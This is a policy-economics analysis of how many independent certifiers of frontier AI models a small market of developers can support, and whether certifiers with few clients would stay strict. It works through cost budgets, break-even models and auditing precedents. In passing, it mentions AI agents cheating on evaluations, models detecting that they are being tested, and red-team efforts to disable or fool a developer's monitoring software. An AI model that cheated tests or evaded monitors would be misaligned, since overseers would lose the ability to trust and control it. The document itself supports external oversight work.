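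In 2024 Deloitte bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that had helped OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models could assist with biological weapons. Deloitte has since contributed to the biology tests that Anthropic runs on its models. The purchase gave scarce experts a much richer owner, but it did not add a supplier. In the same year the network-equipment company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for security flaws, mainly to protect companies that use AI. If large firms enter certification by buying specialists, the number of independent specialists could fall even as funding for their work grows.

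The large firms also do a lot of business with the developers they would assess. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 employees. If the Under Secretary wrote strict conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, some of the richest potential entrants might be unable to serve the largest clients.

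Traditional testing and certification companies, such as UL Solutions, SGS and the German TÜV groups, inspect products ranging from batteries to lifts. UL Solutions has sales of almost $3 billion a year and SGS more than twice that, nearly all from fees paid by the companies whose products or processes they check. Such firms already certify AI developers against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic obtained a certificate from Schellman, a US compliance assessor, in January 2025. The standard covers policies, responsibilities and procedures, and a company can meet it without anyone measuring how dangerous its models are. Even so, the certificate shows that a frontier developer will pay a conventional certifier when its business customers want reassurance.

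### What one assessment takes

Most of the cost is people. According to Kahn, AVERI sought $13 million to cover 14 staff and all its operations for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. METR's accounts suggest a similar mix of pay and other costs. The highest-paid person in its 2024 filing received about $244,000, and salaries made up half of its spending. The rest had to cover costs such as benefits, contractors and computing. A range of $400,000 to $600,000 per staff-year seems reasonable for a certifier, with the upper end allowing for competition with AI developers for staff. Barnes writes that METR's ability to raise money limits its recruitment because pay at AI companies has risen so steeply.

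The number of staff a certifier needs per client depends on how much of the company it must examine. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research ran evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from several major developers, and a team that has built a set of tests can run it on another company's model with little extra work. But testing a finished model reveals only part of the risk, for several reasons given in Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before release, and the company's monitoring and procedures matter as much as the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

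An IVO would need staff at the developer to examine those things. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo employees to work within OpenAI for four months. That is two staff-years, or $0.8 million to $1.2 million at the rates above. They will cover only one danger, that models might subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Keeping six people there all year would cost $2.4 million to $3.6 million. An IVO would also have to cover weapons and cyberattacks and check the company's wider decisions, so a team of 15 is plausible.

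METR has shown that one organisation can assess several developers together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. The other materials, listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), were information about how the companies used and monitored agents, six benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool its monitoring software. METR used the benchmarks and challenges for all four assessments, but the researcher's visit benefited only Anthropic.

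Access costs money before any testing begins, because a certifier has to agree with each developer on what the certifier's staff may see, what they may publish and what the developer may remove. For the METR pilot, the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised on structuring and negotiating the agreements. These terms affect how much work the evaluators can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

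Computing is harder to price because developers usually supply it. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to let external evaluators use their models free of charge. A theft at METR gives an idea of the amounts involved. In March 2026 someone stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 of usage in three weeks. Staff were slow to notice, partly because METR's own evaluations use so much computing and partly because METR did not pay for it. A certifier that had to pay list prices could plausibly spend a few million dollars a year on a demanding client.

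Tests also have to be replaced as agents improve, because evaluators need longer and harder tasks. Evaluators must also check that agents solve tasks honestly, since METR found agents cheating in its own evaluations. Grants give a rough idea of what it costs to build tests. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years, and Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on manipulation by AI models. A certifier that covered several dangers would need several such projects and would have to renew them continually. Sharing tools can reduce the expense. For example, METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, for anyone to use.

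### Security and the price of entry

A certifier may have access to several competitors' unreleased models at once, which makes it a tempting target. METR sorts information by sensitivity and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames. Only the researchers working on a model can see its output. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes a list of approved programs for staff computers, central monitoring, outside experts and security testing at least once a year. These measures helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an auditor checks the design of an organisation's controls at a single point in time. In late 2025, Apollo was working towards the more demanding Type II report, which tests whether the controls operate over a period.

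METR still had two serious security scares in 2026. In one, someone stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server, where a flaw in a home-made application had switched off the login check. In the other, in May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a way for outsiders to reach some sensitive model data. METR found no sign that the attackers got in, but it shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated (METR, 2026). It has since hired a head of security, bought more help from its consultants and made plans to recruit a full-time security engineer. METR would need most of this protection whether it assessed one developer or eight.

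In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that if AI becomes a matter of national security, a government may require certifiers to protect developers' secrets to an expensive standard that the government itself assesses. Leicht argues that this would make it much harder for new certifiers to enter the market and would entrench existing ones. With little fear of new rivals, the existing certifiers would be under less pressure to keep their requirements reasonable. Officials could also control which certifiers existed by deciding who met the standard, even if the law promised an open market.

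In the US, a company needs a facility security clearance for access to classified information, and it can get one only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. If the Under Secretary required a similar clearance for an IVO licence, large contractors such as Deloitte would start well ahead of a new non-profit. A new certifier would also have to pay for a secure office before it earned any fees. At an assumed $500 to $1,000 per square foot, a 5,000-square-foot office would cost $2.5 million to $5 million to build. The certifier would still have to buy approved computers and wait for its staff to get clearances.

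Some barrier is justified, because a careless certifier could leak the models it was supposed to make safer. Leicht prefers a security standard to the other likely response, in which the government exempts sensitive models from private certification. A certifier can lower the barrier by working on the developer's premises and computers, as Apollo is to do at OpenAI. Fewer secrets then leave the company, and the developer bears more of the security cost. But the certifier depends on equipment that its client controls, and it needs more staff for each client.

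### A year's costs

The table combines these figures into a rough annual budget for a certifier that covers the main catastrophic risks. It uses an assumed cost of $400,000 to $600,000 per staff-year and excludes a government-approved secure facility. The staffing and insurance figures are assumptions because no certifier of this kind exists yet.

| Cost | Fixed, per certifier | Added by each client | Assumption |
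|---|---|---|---|
| Building and renewing tests | $4–12 million | None | 10–20 researchers |
| Assessment team | None | $2.4–9 million | 6–15 people all year |
| Computing | $0.5–3 million | $0–3 million | Nothing per client if the developer supplies it |
| Security | $1.5–5 million | Small | 3–6 people, plus consultants and software |
| Management, licensing and legal work | $2–6 million | $0.1–0.5 million | 5–10 people; a negotiated agreement with each client |
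| Insurance | $0.2–1 million | Included in the fixed cost | Professional and cyber cover |
| **Total** | **About $8–27 million** | **About $2.5–12.5 million** | |

As a check on these totals, the 33 technical and operations staff that METR names would cost about $15 million a year at AVERI's cost per person. That would cover both research and assessments, but METR examines only part of what an IVO would have to cover.

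Insurance is the least certain cost. Despite the FRONTIER Act's legal protection for IVOs, a certifier could face a claim if it lost a developer's secrets. Coverage of $50 million at a premium of 1% to 2% would cost $0.5 million to $1 million a year, but an insurer with no record of past claims might charge much more or refuse to provide it.

Contract prices are the most important unknown. Evaluators and developers generally keep them confidential, and a grant to build a test is a poor guide to the fee for a signed opinion that a regulator will rely on. FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from developers, which helps readers judge its independence but does not reveal its contract prices. Without prices, one can estimate the revenue a certifier needs but not how much it would receive. A top-tier developer could certainly afford the service, because even $12.5 million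 is less than 0.4% of that tier's minimum of $3.3 billion a year in AI spending. But the fees must also cover the certifier's fixed costs, so the number of certifiers that can survive depends on how many clients share those costs.

### Governments that test for free

Developers can already get some expert testing without paying for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, tests frontier models before and after release. The government gave its forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, more than ten times METR's spending in 2024. The US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements and has published assessments of Chinese models. Both can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that few private certifiers could obtain.

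Free government testing could take business from private certifiers where certification is voluntary. A developer that has let AISI examine its model can tell customers so, and may see little reason to pay for a similar test under California's law. The effect would be smaller under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer would have to hire an IVO even if the government had already tested its model. Public bodies would still compete with certifiers for the same few specialists. One House proposal would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, which could pay for about 200 people at AVERI's cost per head, several times METR's current staff.

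Governments also support private evaluators and buy their services. AISI is among METR's donors, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, says in *Partnering with Irregular* that both Anthropic and the British government use the company's system for scoring cyber risks. AISI has also released its evaluation software, Inspect, for free, so a new certifier doesn't have to build its own. In Europe, private groups also help the AI Office. Founders Pledge argues that the Office lacks the capacity to enforce the rules on its own, and its grant to FAR.AI pays for manipulation tests that the Office needs.

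A government that relies on private certifiers would still need many of the same skills. Leicht points out that officials can identify an unusually dangerous model only by examining models much as a private certifier does, so the country pays for two similar sets of experts. He finds this duplication tolerable but worries that politicians will see private certifiers at work and neglect the public body. The government would then have trouble judging whether the certifiers it licensed were any good.

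## How many certifiers can so few customers support?

Six frontier developers could pay for three certifiers. But if each developer chooses its own certifier and bargains over the fee, the market will more likely settle at one or two, because there are so few contracts to compete for.

### The scale argument

Hadfield and Clark note in *Regulatory Markets* that a private regulator needs several clients and must also risk losing some, because the risk keeps it investing in better methods. These requirements conflict when there are few clients. A certifier with 100 clients can lose five in a year, learn that its reports were too slow, and speed them up, but one with two clients loses half its business when one leaves, and may have to close before it can improve.

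Suppose a certifier needs two clients to cover its costs and a third to survive losing one. Six or eight developers could then support two certifiers, but five could support only one.

Hadfield and Clark's illustration assumes 100 to 200 clients per regulator, and a real auditing programme has a similar ratio. The programme, which Clark and Hadfield describe, audits makers of medical devices for several countries at once. In August 2018 it had 14 auditing organisations, some of them still on probation, and 2,711 participating manufacturers, or about 194 per auditor. All the developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would add only 3% or 4% to the client list of one auditor that size.

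A larger industry can also lack competition. Hadfield and Clark warn that one regulator may take too much of the market, that clients may find it too costly to switch, or that the regulators may collude. Collusion is easier in a small market. Three certifiers with two clients each could leave one another's clients alone without discussing it, because each would expect retaliation for poaching.

Hadfield and Clark's remedy of licensing certifiers across many countries would work for a product like facial recognition, which different companies sell in different countries. But the leading AI developers are largely the same companies in the United States and the European Union. A certifier with a second licence could sell more services to its existing clients but would gain few new ones.

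The formal model in *Both eyes open* can't show how a market with few clients would behave, because it assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. In the model, though, a regulator that invests in good tools and staff loses money unless the government pays it extra. The reasoning is that good regulation may cost more than AI companies will pay for it.

### A break-even model

A simple model shows how the number of clients limits the number of certifiers. Let *N* be the number of clients, *p* the yearly fee each one pays, *v* the yearly cost of assessing one client, and *F* the yearly fixed cost of running a certifier, such as building tests and keeping secrets safe. Each client contributes *p* − *v* towards fixed costs, so all the clients together contribute *N*(*p* − *v*). If *n* certifiers share the market, their fixed costs add up to *nF*. The largest number that can break even is therefore

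*n* = *N*(*p* − *v*) / *F*, rounded down.

If six clients each pay $5 million and each costs $2 million to serve, together they contribute 6 × $3 million, or $18 million, toward certifiers' fixed costs. At a fixed cost of $6 million per certifier, that supports exactly three certifiers with two clients each. The next table shows one certifier's yearly accounts as it gains clients.

| Clients | Revenue | Total cost | Profit or loss |
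|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $8 million | −$3 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 3 | $15 million | $12 million | +$3 million |
| 6 | $30 million | $18 million | +$12 million |

If one developer moves to a rival certifier, the certifier it leaves sees its revenue fall by half but its costs fall by only a fifth, so it goes from breaking even to losing $3 million a year. The rival gains $3 million a year. If the losing certifier then closes, its remaining client will probably go to the certifier that still has two clients, which would leave two certifiers with three clients each.

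Even before that, the three certifiers are only just surviving. Breaking even leaves nothing to save for a bad year or to repay investors.

### What realistic costs do to the count

These figures are probably too low. The rough budget for a certifier covering the main catastrophic risks came to $8 million to $27 million a year in fixed costs, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million for each client. The table below keeps the contribution of $3 million per client and varies the other two numbers. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would likely supply five to eight clients. The high estimate is that twelve companies would need a compliance audit, so the last column shows what would happen if they all also had to hire an IVO.

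| Fixed cost per certifier | Clients each certifier needs | Certifiers with 5 clients | With 6 | With 8 | With 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| $8 million | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $15 million | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $27 million | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second column is the minimum viable scale, counted in clients. The table allows only whole contracts, which lowers one result. With eight clients and a fixed cost of $8 million, the formula gives exactly three certifiers. But two of them would have three clients each and the third would have only two, which would contribute $6 million, too little to cover its $8 million fixed cost.

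Higher fees would support more certifiers. Solving the formula for the fee shows that *n* certifiers need *v* + *nF*/*N* from each client. With six clients and the lowest costs in the budget, two certifiers would need about $5.2 million a year from each developer, and three would need $6.5 million. With the highest costs, the fees would be $21.5 million and $26 million.

Brundage and colleagues provide the best available estimates of audit prices, though they stress that these are very uncertain. They grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve:

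- At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- At the next level, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence. This might cost $1 million or more.
- The two highest levels require continuous access to the company and could cost several million dollars a year.

If six developers each bought two $1 million audits a year, certifiers would earn $12 million in total. If one certifier with the lowest fixed costs earned all of it, it would have $4 million left after those costs to assess all six developers, less than a third of the amount budgeted for that work. Only the prices for continuous access would bring in nearly enough to support two or three low-cost certifiers, and none of the estimates approaches $20 million. So if IVO fees resemble what these experts expect, the market will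 support few certifiers, or the certifiers will have to cover fewer dangers.

A certifier that receives grants or sells other products could manage with fewer clients, because outside income has the same effect in the model as lowering *F*. A $4 million annual grant would let a certifier with $6 million in fixed costs survive on one client.

### Fees fall when a rival arrives

The model treats the fee as given, but competing certifiers will undercut one another. Economists study this effect by asking how large a market must be before another firm can enter. Bresnahan and Reiss (1987) define the entry threshold for a monopoly as the market size at which one firm's revenue, less the cost of serving its customers, just covers its fixed costs. The threshold for a duopoly is the size at which a second firm can just cover its own fixed costs while competing with the first.

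In the certification example, the monopoly threshold is two clients. The duopoly threshold would be four if a second certifier could charge the same fee as the first, and higher if the two undercut each other. The ratio between thresholds, measured in customers per firm, therefore indicates how much competition reduces profits, even when nobody can observe prices or costs.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated these thresholds for doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns. The towns were at least 20 miles from the next town of 1,000 people, so most residents had to use local suppliers. A lone doctor or dentist needed a town of 700 to 900 people. In one version of the estimates, a town needed nearly four times as many people to support two doctors as to support one, or almost twice as many per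 doctor. A third doctor raised the requirement per doctor by only about 10%, and a fourth did not raise it at all. Tyre dealers followed a similar pattern, while the number of people needed per plumber stayed about the same however many plumbers a town had.

The study concluded that most of the increase in competition comes with the second and third firms, and that once a town has three to five, another makes little difference. However, when Bresnahan and Reiss telephoned tyre dealers for quotes, they found no clear price difference between towns with one dealer and towns with two. Prices were lower in towns with three or more dealers, and about 8% lower with five than with one. In the San Francisco Bay Area, which had over 200 listed dealers, prices were roughly another 20% lower.

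If certifiers behaved like the doctors, the arrival of a second certifier would cut each client's contribution from $3 million to about $1.5 million. Each certifier would then need four clients instead of two. Two certifiers would need eight clients, but the example market has only six developers. It could support three certifiers at the original fee but only one at the lower fee.

This comparison is limited because a town's patients are numerous and each have little bargaining power, whereas a certifier's clients are few and very large. The ratios may also partly reflect higher costs for firms that enter later. And the study measured competition through profits and prices, so it can't show whether two or three certifiers would be enough to keep testing strict. Still, the second tyre dealer in a town had no clear effect on prices, which is some reason to aim for three certifiers rather than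 two.

How far fees would fall depends on how similar the certifiers are. Bresnahan and Reiss note that if the firms in their worked example competed purely on price, the market would be a natural monopoly, so only one firm could survive. If two identical certifiers bid for a contract, each would accept any fee above the $2 million cost of serving the client, because even a small contribution towards fixed costs is better than none. They would undercut each other until the fee was close to $2 million, and neither could then pay its fixed costs.

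Hadfield and Clark's rule that private regulators should compete only on cost and efficiency pushes the market in this direction. In practice, certifiers would differ in expertise and reputation, and few would have enough spare staff to take on all six developers at once. Both would slow the fall in fees. In a standard textbook model of milder competition, total spending is fixed and the number of firms equals the square root of the ratio of spending to the cost of entry. With $30 million in fees and $6 million in fixed costs, the model gives 2.2, or two certifiers, and doubling that number would take four times the spending.

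### When certifiers compete by spending more

Certifiers might instead compete by improving their tests, which would raise their fixed costs. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton examined how markets develop when firms make investments they can't recover if they leave. In some industries, technology largely determines the size of this investment, and a larger market has room for more firms. In others, firms attract customers by spending more on advertising or research. When such a market grows, the firms may spend more, and a few companies can continue to dominate it however large it becomes.

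*Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) compared both types of industry and found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Where technology determines the cost of entry, a few firms are less likely to dominate, and their minimum market share falls faster as the market grows.

Certification for frontier AI will probably resemble the industries where firms compete through research. That is largely what Hadfield and Clark want, but extra income may then not bring in more certifiers. If the fee in the example rose from $5 million to $8 million, each client would contribute $6 million instead of $3 million. If every certifier then doubled its fixed spending to $12 million to keep up with its rivals, six clients would still support three certifiers, though the public would get better tests.

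Certifiers would also have to spend more because they need to keep replacing tests. Brundage and colleagues think automation and spreading the initial investment over more audits could make each audit cheaper. But they add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the dangers grow, which could cancel the savings.

Investments that a firm can't recover also affect how quickly it leaves a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where such costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This suggests that firms stay in a crowded market once they have paid for a plant they can't sell. A certifier that has already built its tests and a secure office might likewise stay open after losing a client, hoping to win another. It probably wouldn't last as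 long as a chemical producer, because most of its costs are salaries it must keep paying. Even so, the market could have more certifiers in its first few years than it can sustain.

### Few clients, but rich ones

These estimates may seem too pessimistic given how much money the developers have. Suppose each of three certifiers has fixed costs of $50 million a year, nearly twice the highest estimate in the budget. At $500,000 per staff-year, that would pay for 100 people before any client work, about three times the technical and operations staff that METR lists. The three certifiers' fixed costs would total $150 million a year, or $25 million for each of six developers. That is 0.125% of a developer's revenue if it earns $20 billion a year. Even for a company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier, it would be less than 1% of yearly AI spending.

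The developers could even afford to protect certifiers against losing a client. A certifier with two clients can survive on one if each pays the full $50 million. That would cost the six developers $300 million a year, a small sum for most of them. So the number of clients doesn't have to limit certifiers' income, and a legislature needn't accept poorly staffed certifiers just because there are only six companies to pay for them.

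But someone has to make the developers pay. One certifier serving all six would need only $8.3 million from each towards its fixed costs. With three certifiers, each developer would have to contribute $25 million, and the extra $16.7 million would pay for rivals it might never use rather than for more testing. The public and the other developers share the benefit of having those rivals, so a company negotiating for itself has little reason to contribute. If one certifier asked for $27 million, enough to cover its fixed costs and $2 million of assessment work, a rival with spare staff could profitably offer to do the job for much less.

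Larger fees also don't create more clients. The six developers still have only six main contracts to award, and larger fixed costs make each contract more important. In the original example, a certifier that loses one of its two clients has $5 million in revenue and a loss of $3 million. In the $50 million version, it has $27 million in revenue and a loss of $25 million. The larger certifier would be better equipped than the smaller one but would run out of money sooner without large reserves.

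### Large contracts and costly switching

Economists call sales lumpy when they come in a few large orders instead of many small ones. Lumpy sales make it hard for a new certifier to enter the market, because it can't start small and grow. It has to build tests, hire specialists and secure its offices before it can compete for any contract.

Suppose two certifiers each have three of the six clients and earn $3 million a year. By the formula, there is room for a third. But if contracts last three years and expire at different times, only two come up for renewal each year. A newcomer with a one-in-three chance of winning each contract would wait an average of 18 months for its first client, losing $6 million a year. It would wait about another 18 months for its second, losing $3 million a year. By then it would have lost about $13.5 million and would only be breaking even, so it couldn't repay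 its investors from profits.

An investor who worked this out would not fund a new certifier unless fees were likely to rise or the certifier had other income. The two existing certifiers could then keep earning profits that should, in theory, attract a competitor. The break-even formula gives the number of certifiers that can survive once they have clients, but fewer may choose to enter.

Switching costs make it harder for a new certifier to win clients. A developer that changes certifier must negotiate new access terms, explain its systems to new people and show its secrets to another organisation. If this costs $4 million and the new contract lasts three years, the current certifier can charge up to about $1.3 million a year more than a rival without losing the client. Embedding certifiers' staff inside developers would probably raise the cost of switching further.

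High switching costs can make a market look more competitive than it is. They protect certifiers' fees, so three certifiers might survive where open competition would leave one or two. But if no client would ever switch, the three are in effect separate monopolies, and the risk of losing clients, which Hadfield and Clark rely on, is gone.

The need for secrecy could narrow a developer's choice further. Brundage and colleagues mention concerns that information could spread between AI companies that share an auditor, so a developer might refuse to hire a certifier that already works for its closest competitor. This would help keep at least two certifiers in business, since two developers that refused to share would need one each. But if there were only three certifiers, a developer unhappy with its own might have only one acceptable alternative.

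### The bargaining power of large clients

A client that provides half of a certifier's income can demand a discount. In the original example, losing a client would cost the certifier $5 million in fees and save it $2 million in work, so it would be better off accepting any fee above $2 million than losing the client. If both clients realized this, they could push its revenue down from $10 million to just over $4 million, while its costs stayed at $10 million. A certifier with 200 clients could refuse such a demand, because losing one client would cost it only 0.5% of its revenue and giving in might encourage the others to ask. A large client's bargaining power could also help it get a more lenient assessment.

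The developers' power has limits, however. Under the FRONTIER Act, a top-tier company could not go without an IVO, so it could threaten to leave its certifier only if another had the staff to take it on. A sole certifier would have the advantage instead and could charge far more than its costs. The fee in the model could therefore be anywhere from just above $2 million to many times that, depending on how many certifiers had room for another client.

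Developers as a group would benefit from keeping several certifiers in business, even though each would gain from pressing its own certifier for a discount. A large developer could help a new certifier enter the market by promising it a long contract before it had any other clients. The contract would cover the early losses that deter investors, but the new certifier would then depend on the company it was supposed to assess for all its income.

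## Why would a certifier with few clients stay strict?

A certifier with two or three clients has a strong financial reason to go easy on each of them, because losing one could put it out of business. Concern for its reputation, government payments, or the threat of losing its licence might still keep it strict. But these incentives would probably be weaker in a market of six developers than in one of hundreds.

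### How much income comes from one client

A certifier with *k* clients that pay equal fees gets 1/*k* of its fee income from each. That is half with two clients, a third with three and a sixth with six.

Financial auditors have rules about this kind of fee dependence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes an ethics code for accountants worldwide, set them out in *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). If an audit client in which the public has a special interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives its opinion. After five such years, the firm must normally give up the client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and the firm must consider an outside review but doesn't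 have to resign.

A certifier with *k* clients that pay equal fees gets 1/*k* of its income from each, so it needs at least seven clients to stay within 15%. Even a monopoly that served all five to eight developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier might break the rule. Two certifiers would need 14 clients between them, and three would need 21. The table shows how much of its income a certifier would get from each client if certifiers divided the developers as evenly as possible.

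| Developers | One certifier | Two certifiers | Three certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 33–50% | 50–100% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 13% | 25% | 33–50% |
| 14 | 7% | 14% | 20–25% |
| 21 | 5% | 9–10% | 14% |

Unequal fees make the threshold harder to meet. If one developer paid twice as much as each of the others, its certifier would need 13 clients to keep that developer's share of fees below 15%. British rules are stricter. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, a listed client should normally provide no more than 5% of an auditor's fee income, so an auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least 20 of them.

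A firm with other business could easily meet the 15% limit, because the international code counts all of the firm's fees. Deloitte could certify a single AI developer and stay far below it. But a specialist with two clients paying $5 million each would need about $33 million in total fees, including $23 million from other customers. Grants would not help it meet the limit as written, because they are not fees, though they would make it less dependent on the two clients in practice.

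IESBA identifies two dangers that apply to any certifier. The auditor has a self-interest in keeping the fees, and the client can intimidate the auditor by threatening to take them away. The 15% figure is a convention, not a measured point at which auditors become lenient. The code covers accountants, and a regulator of AI certifiers could choose a different limit.

As an exception, IESBA lets an auditor keep a client beyond five years if a regulator or professional body agrees that this serves the public interest, for example because no other suitable firm could do the audit. An outside accountant must then review the work every year. If a regulator copied these rules for frontier AI, most certifiers would probably need the exception, because the market would be too small to offer many alternatives.

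### What a lenient certifier stands to lose

The usual reason to expect strictness is that a certifier's opinion is valuable only if people believe it. If a certifier approves a dangerous model and the truth comes out, it may lose its other clients as well. Leniency would then earn a fee this year but lose many years of later fees.

How well this works depends on how much profit the certifier has to lose. In the earlier break-even example, each client contributes $3 million a year towards fixed costs of $6 million. Suppose a developer will leave if its certifier is strict. By being lenient, the certifier keeps the developer's $3 million a year but risks an exposure that would end its business. If *r* is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money, *c* is each client's contribution and *F* is the fixed cost, strictness is more profitable only if the yearly chance of exposure is at least

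*rc* / [(*k* − 1)*c* − *F*].

The bottom of the fraction is the profit that remains after the client leaves. At a discount rate of 10%, a certifier with six clients would stay strict if the chance of exposure was above 3.3% a year. With four clients, the chance would have to be above 10%. With three, no chance of exposure would be high enough, because a certifier that lost one client would have no profit left to protect. A certifier with 200 clients and fixed costs of $100 million would stay strict even if the chance was only 0.06%.

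When more certifiers enter the market, their incentive to be honest can weaken. If competition leaves each certifier only just covering its costs, a good reputation has no financial value beyond keeping it in business.

A lax certifier is also less likely to be exposed in frontier AI than in many other fields. A bond investor eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but a careless assessment of an AI model may go unnoticed for years. If the law requires developers to buy certification, a certifier with a poor public reputation can still sell it while it is licensed. The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A bad reputation would therefore hurt a certifier mainly through the reactions of officials, courts and developers' customers.

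Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the reputation argument in a formal model of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The agencies had argued that inflating ratings would put their reputation at too much risk. In the model, this holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings with certainty. A good reputation can also give an agency a reason to cheat, because it can sell inflated ratings when investors trust it.

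Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top AAA rating from the three main agencies rose over eight years, other things being equal. This fits the prediction, but a trend alone cannot show that the agencies knew the ratings were too high.

Frontier AI assessment resembles the complex products in this model, and a specialist certifier might do almost no other business. UL Solutions, which tests many kinds of products, would risk far more than it could gain by misjudging an AI model for a $5 million fee. This favors letting large testing firms become certifiers. However, income from other work helps only if it comes from other customers. If an accounting firm also sold consulting to the developer it assessed, that income would give it another reason to please the developer.

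Whether reputation keeps a certifier strict also depends on who reads its certificates. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system can't repeat a frontier safety assessment, so it would have to take the certificate largely on trust. The government is better able to question the certificate, provided it has kept enough experts of its own.

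These models assume that certifiers want to make money, but some existing evaluators clearly have other motives. METR, for example, refuses payment for assessing frontier models. A non-profit like that might stay strict even if it lost a client. If developers choose their certifiers, however, the client may go to someone more lenient, and the strict certifier would assess fewer models.

### Does honest certification need a monopoly?

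Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, argues that honest certification is a natural monopoly because a certifier with all the future business has more to lose by lying. This argument doesn't depend on the cost of building tests, since in his model a second certifier could test products just as cheaply as the first.

In each period of the model, a new producer arrives with one product to sell. Its quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers discover it only after paying. Without certification, they pay the average, 0.5. A certifier can measure the quality exactly at a cost *c* and charges a fee *p*. Producers with quality above 2*p* pay for certification. The rest sell uncertified at a price of *p*, their average quality. The certifier's expected profit from honest work is therefore (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period.

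The certifier can also offer to certify a product at the top quality, 1, in return for a bribe. A producer who would otherwise sell uncertified gains 1 − *p* from this false certificate, so that is the most the producer would pay. The certifier receives only a fraction λ of the bribe's value, because the payment may have to take an inefficient form to stay hidden. If buyers catch the certifier lying, they never trust it again. It stays honest if

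λ(1 − *p*) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*),

where δ is the value today of one dollar received next period. The left side is the gain from one bribe, and the right side is the value of all future honest work.

Suppose testing is free, bribes keep their full value and the fee is 0.25. A bribe is worth 0.75, while honest work earns an average of 0.125 per period. A single certifier stays honest if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.857. If two certifiers share the work equally, each can still collect a full bribe but has only half as much future profit to lose, so each must be more patient, with a δ of at least 0.923. With three certifiers, δ must be at least 0.947.

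Strausz proves that at the lowest fee compatible with honesty, one certifier must serve the whole market. At higher fees, several certifiers can stay honest if they are patient enough, but price competition then drives the fee down until one certifier serves the whole market. This last step assumes that buyers will trust the cheapest certifier among those whose fees are high enough to support honesty.

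To stay honest, even a monopolist sometimes has to charge more than the fee that would maximise its profit if its honesty were assured. A higher fee means that fewer producers pay for certification, which raises the average quality of uncertified products. Producers then gain less from a false certificate and offer smaller bribes. This points to a risk for Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because regulators that compete only on cost and efficiency may charge fees so low that they have too little future profit to lose.

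Several of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly:

- Buyers learn a product's true quality after every purchase. If they rarely found out about unsafe models, even a monopolist would have less reason to be honest.
- Producers can choose not to buy certification, so a certifier that loses public trust loses its income. A legal requirement would weaken that link.
- A producer pays one bribe and leaves the market. A frontier developer would return every year and could reward a lenient certifier with many years of fees.
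- Buyers permanently stop trusting a certifier caught lying. That would be hard to do if the law required a certificate and only one organisation could issue it.

The last assumption is a problem for the case for monopoly. A single certifier has the most to lose if people abandon it, but those people may be least able to leave because there is no other certifier to use.

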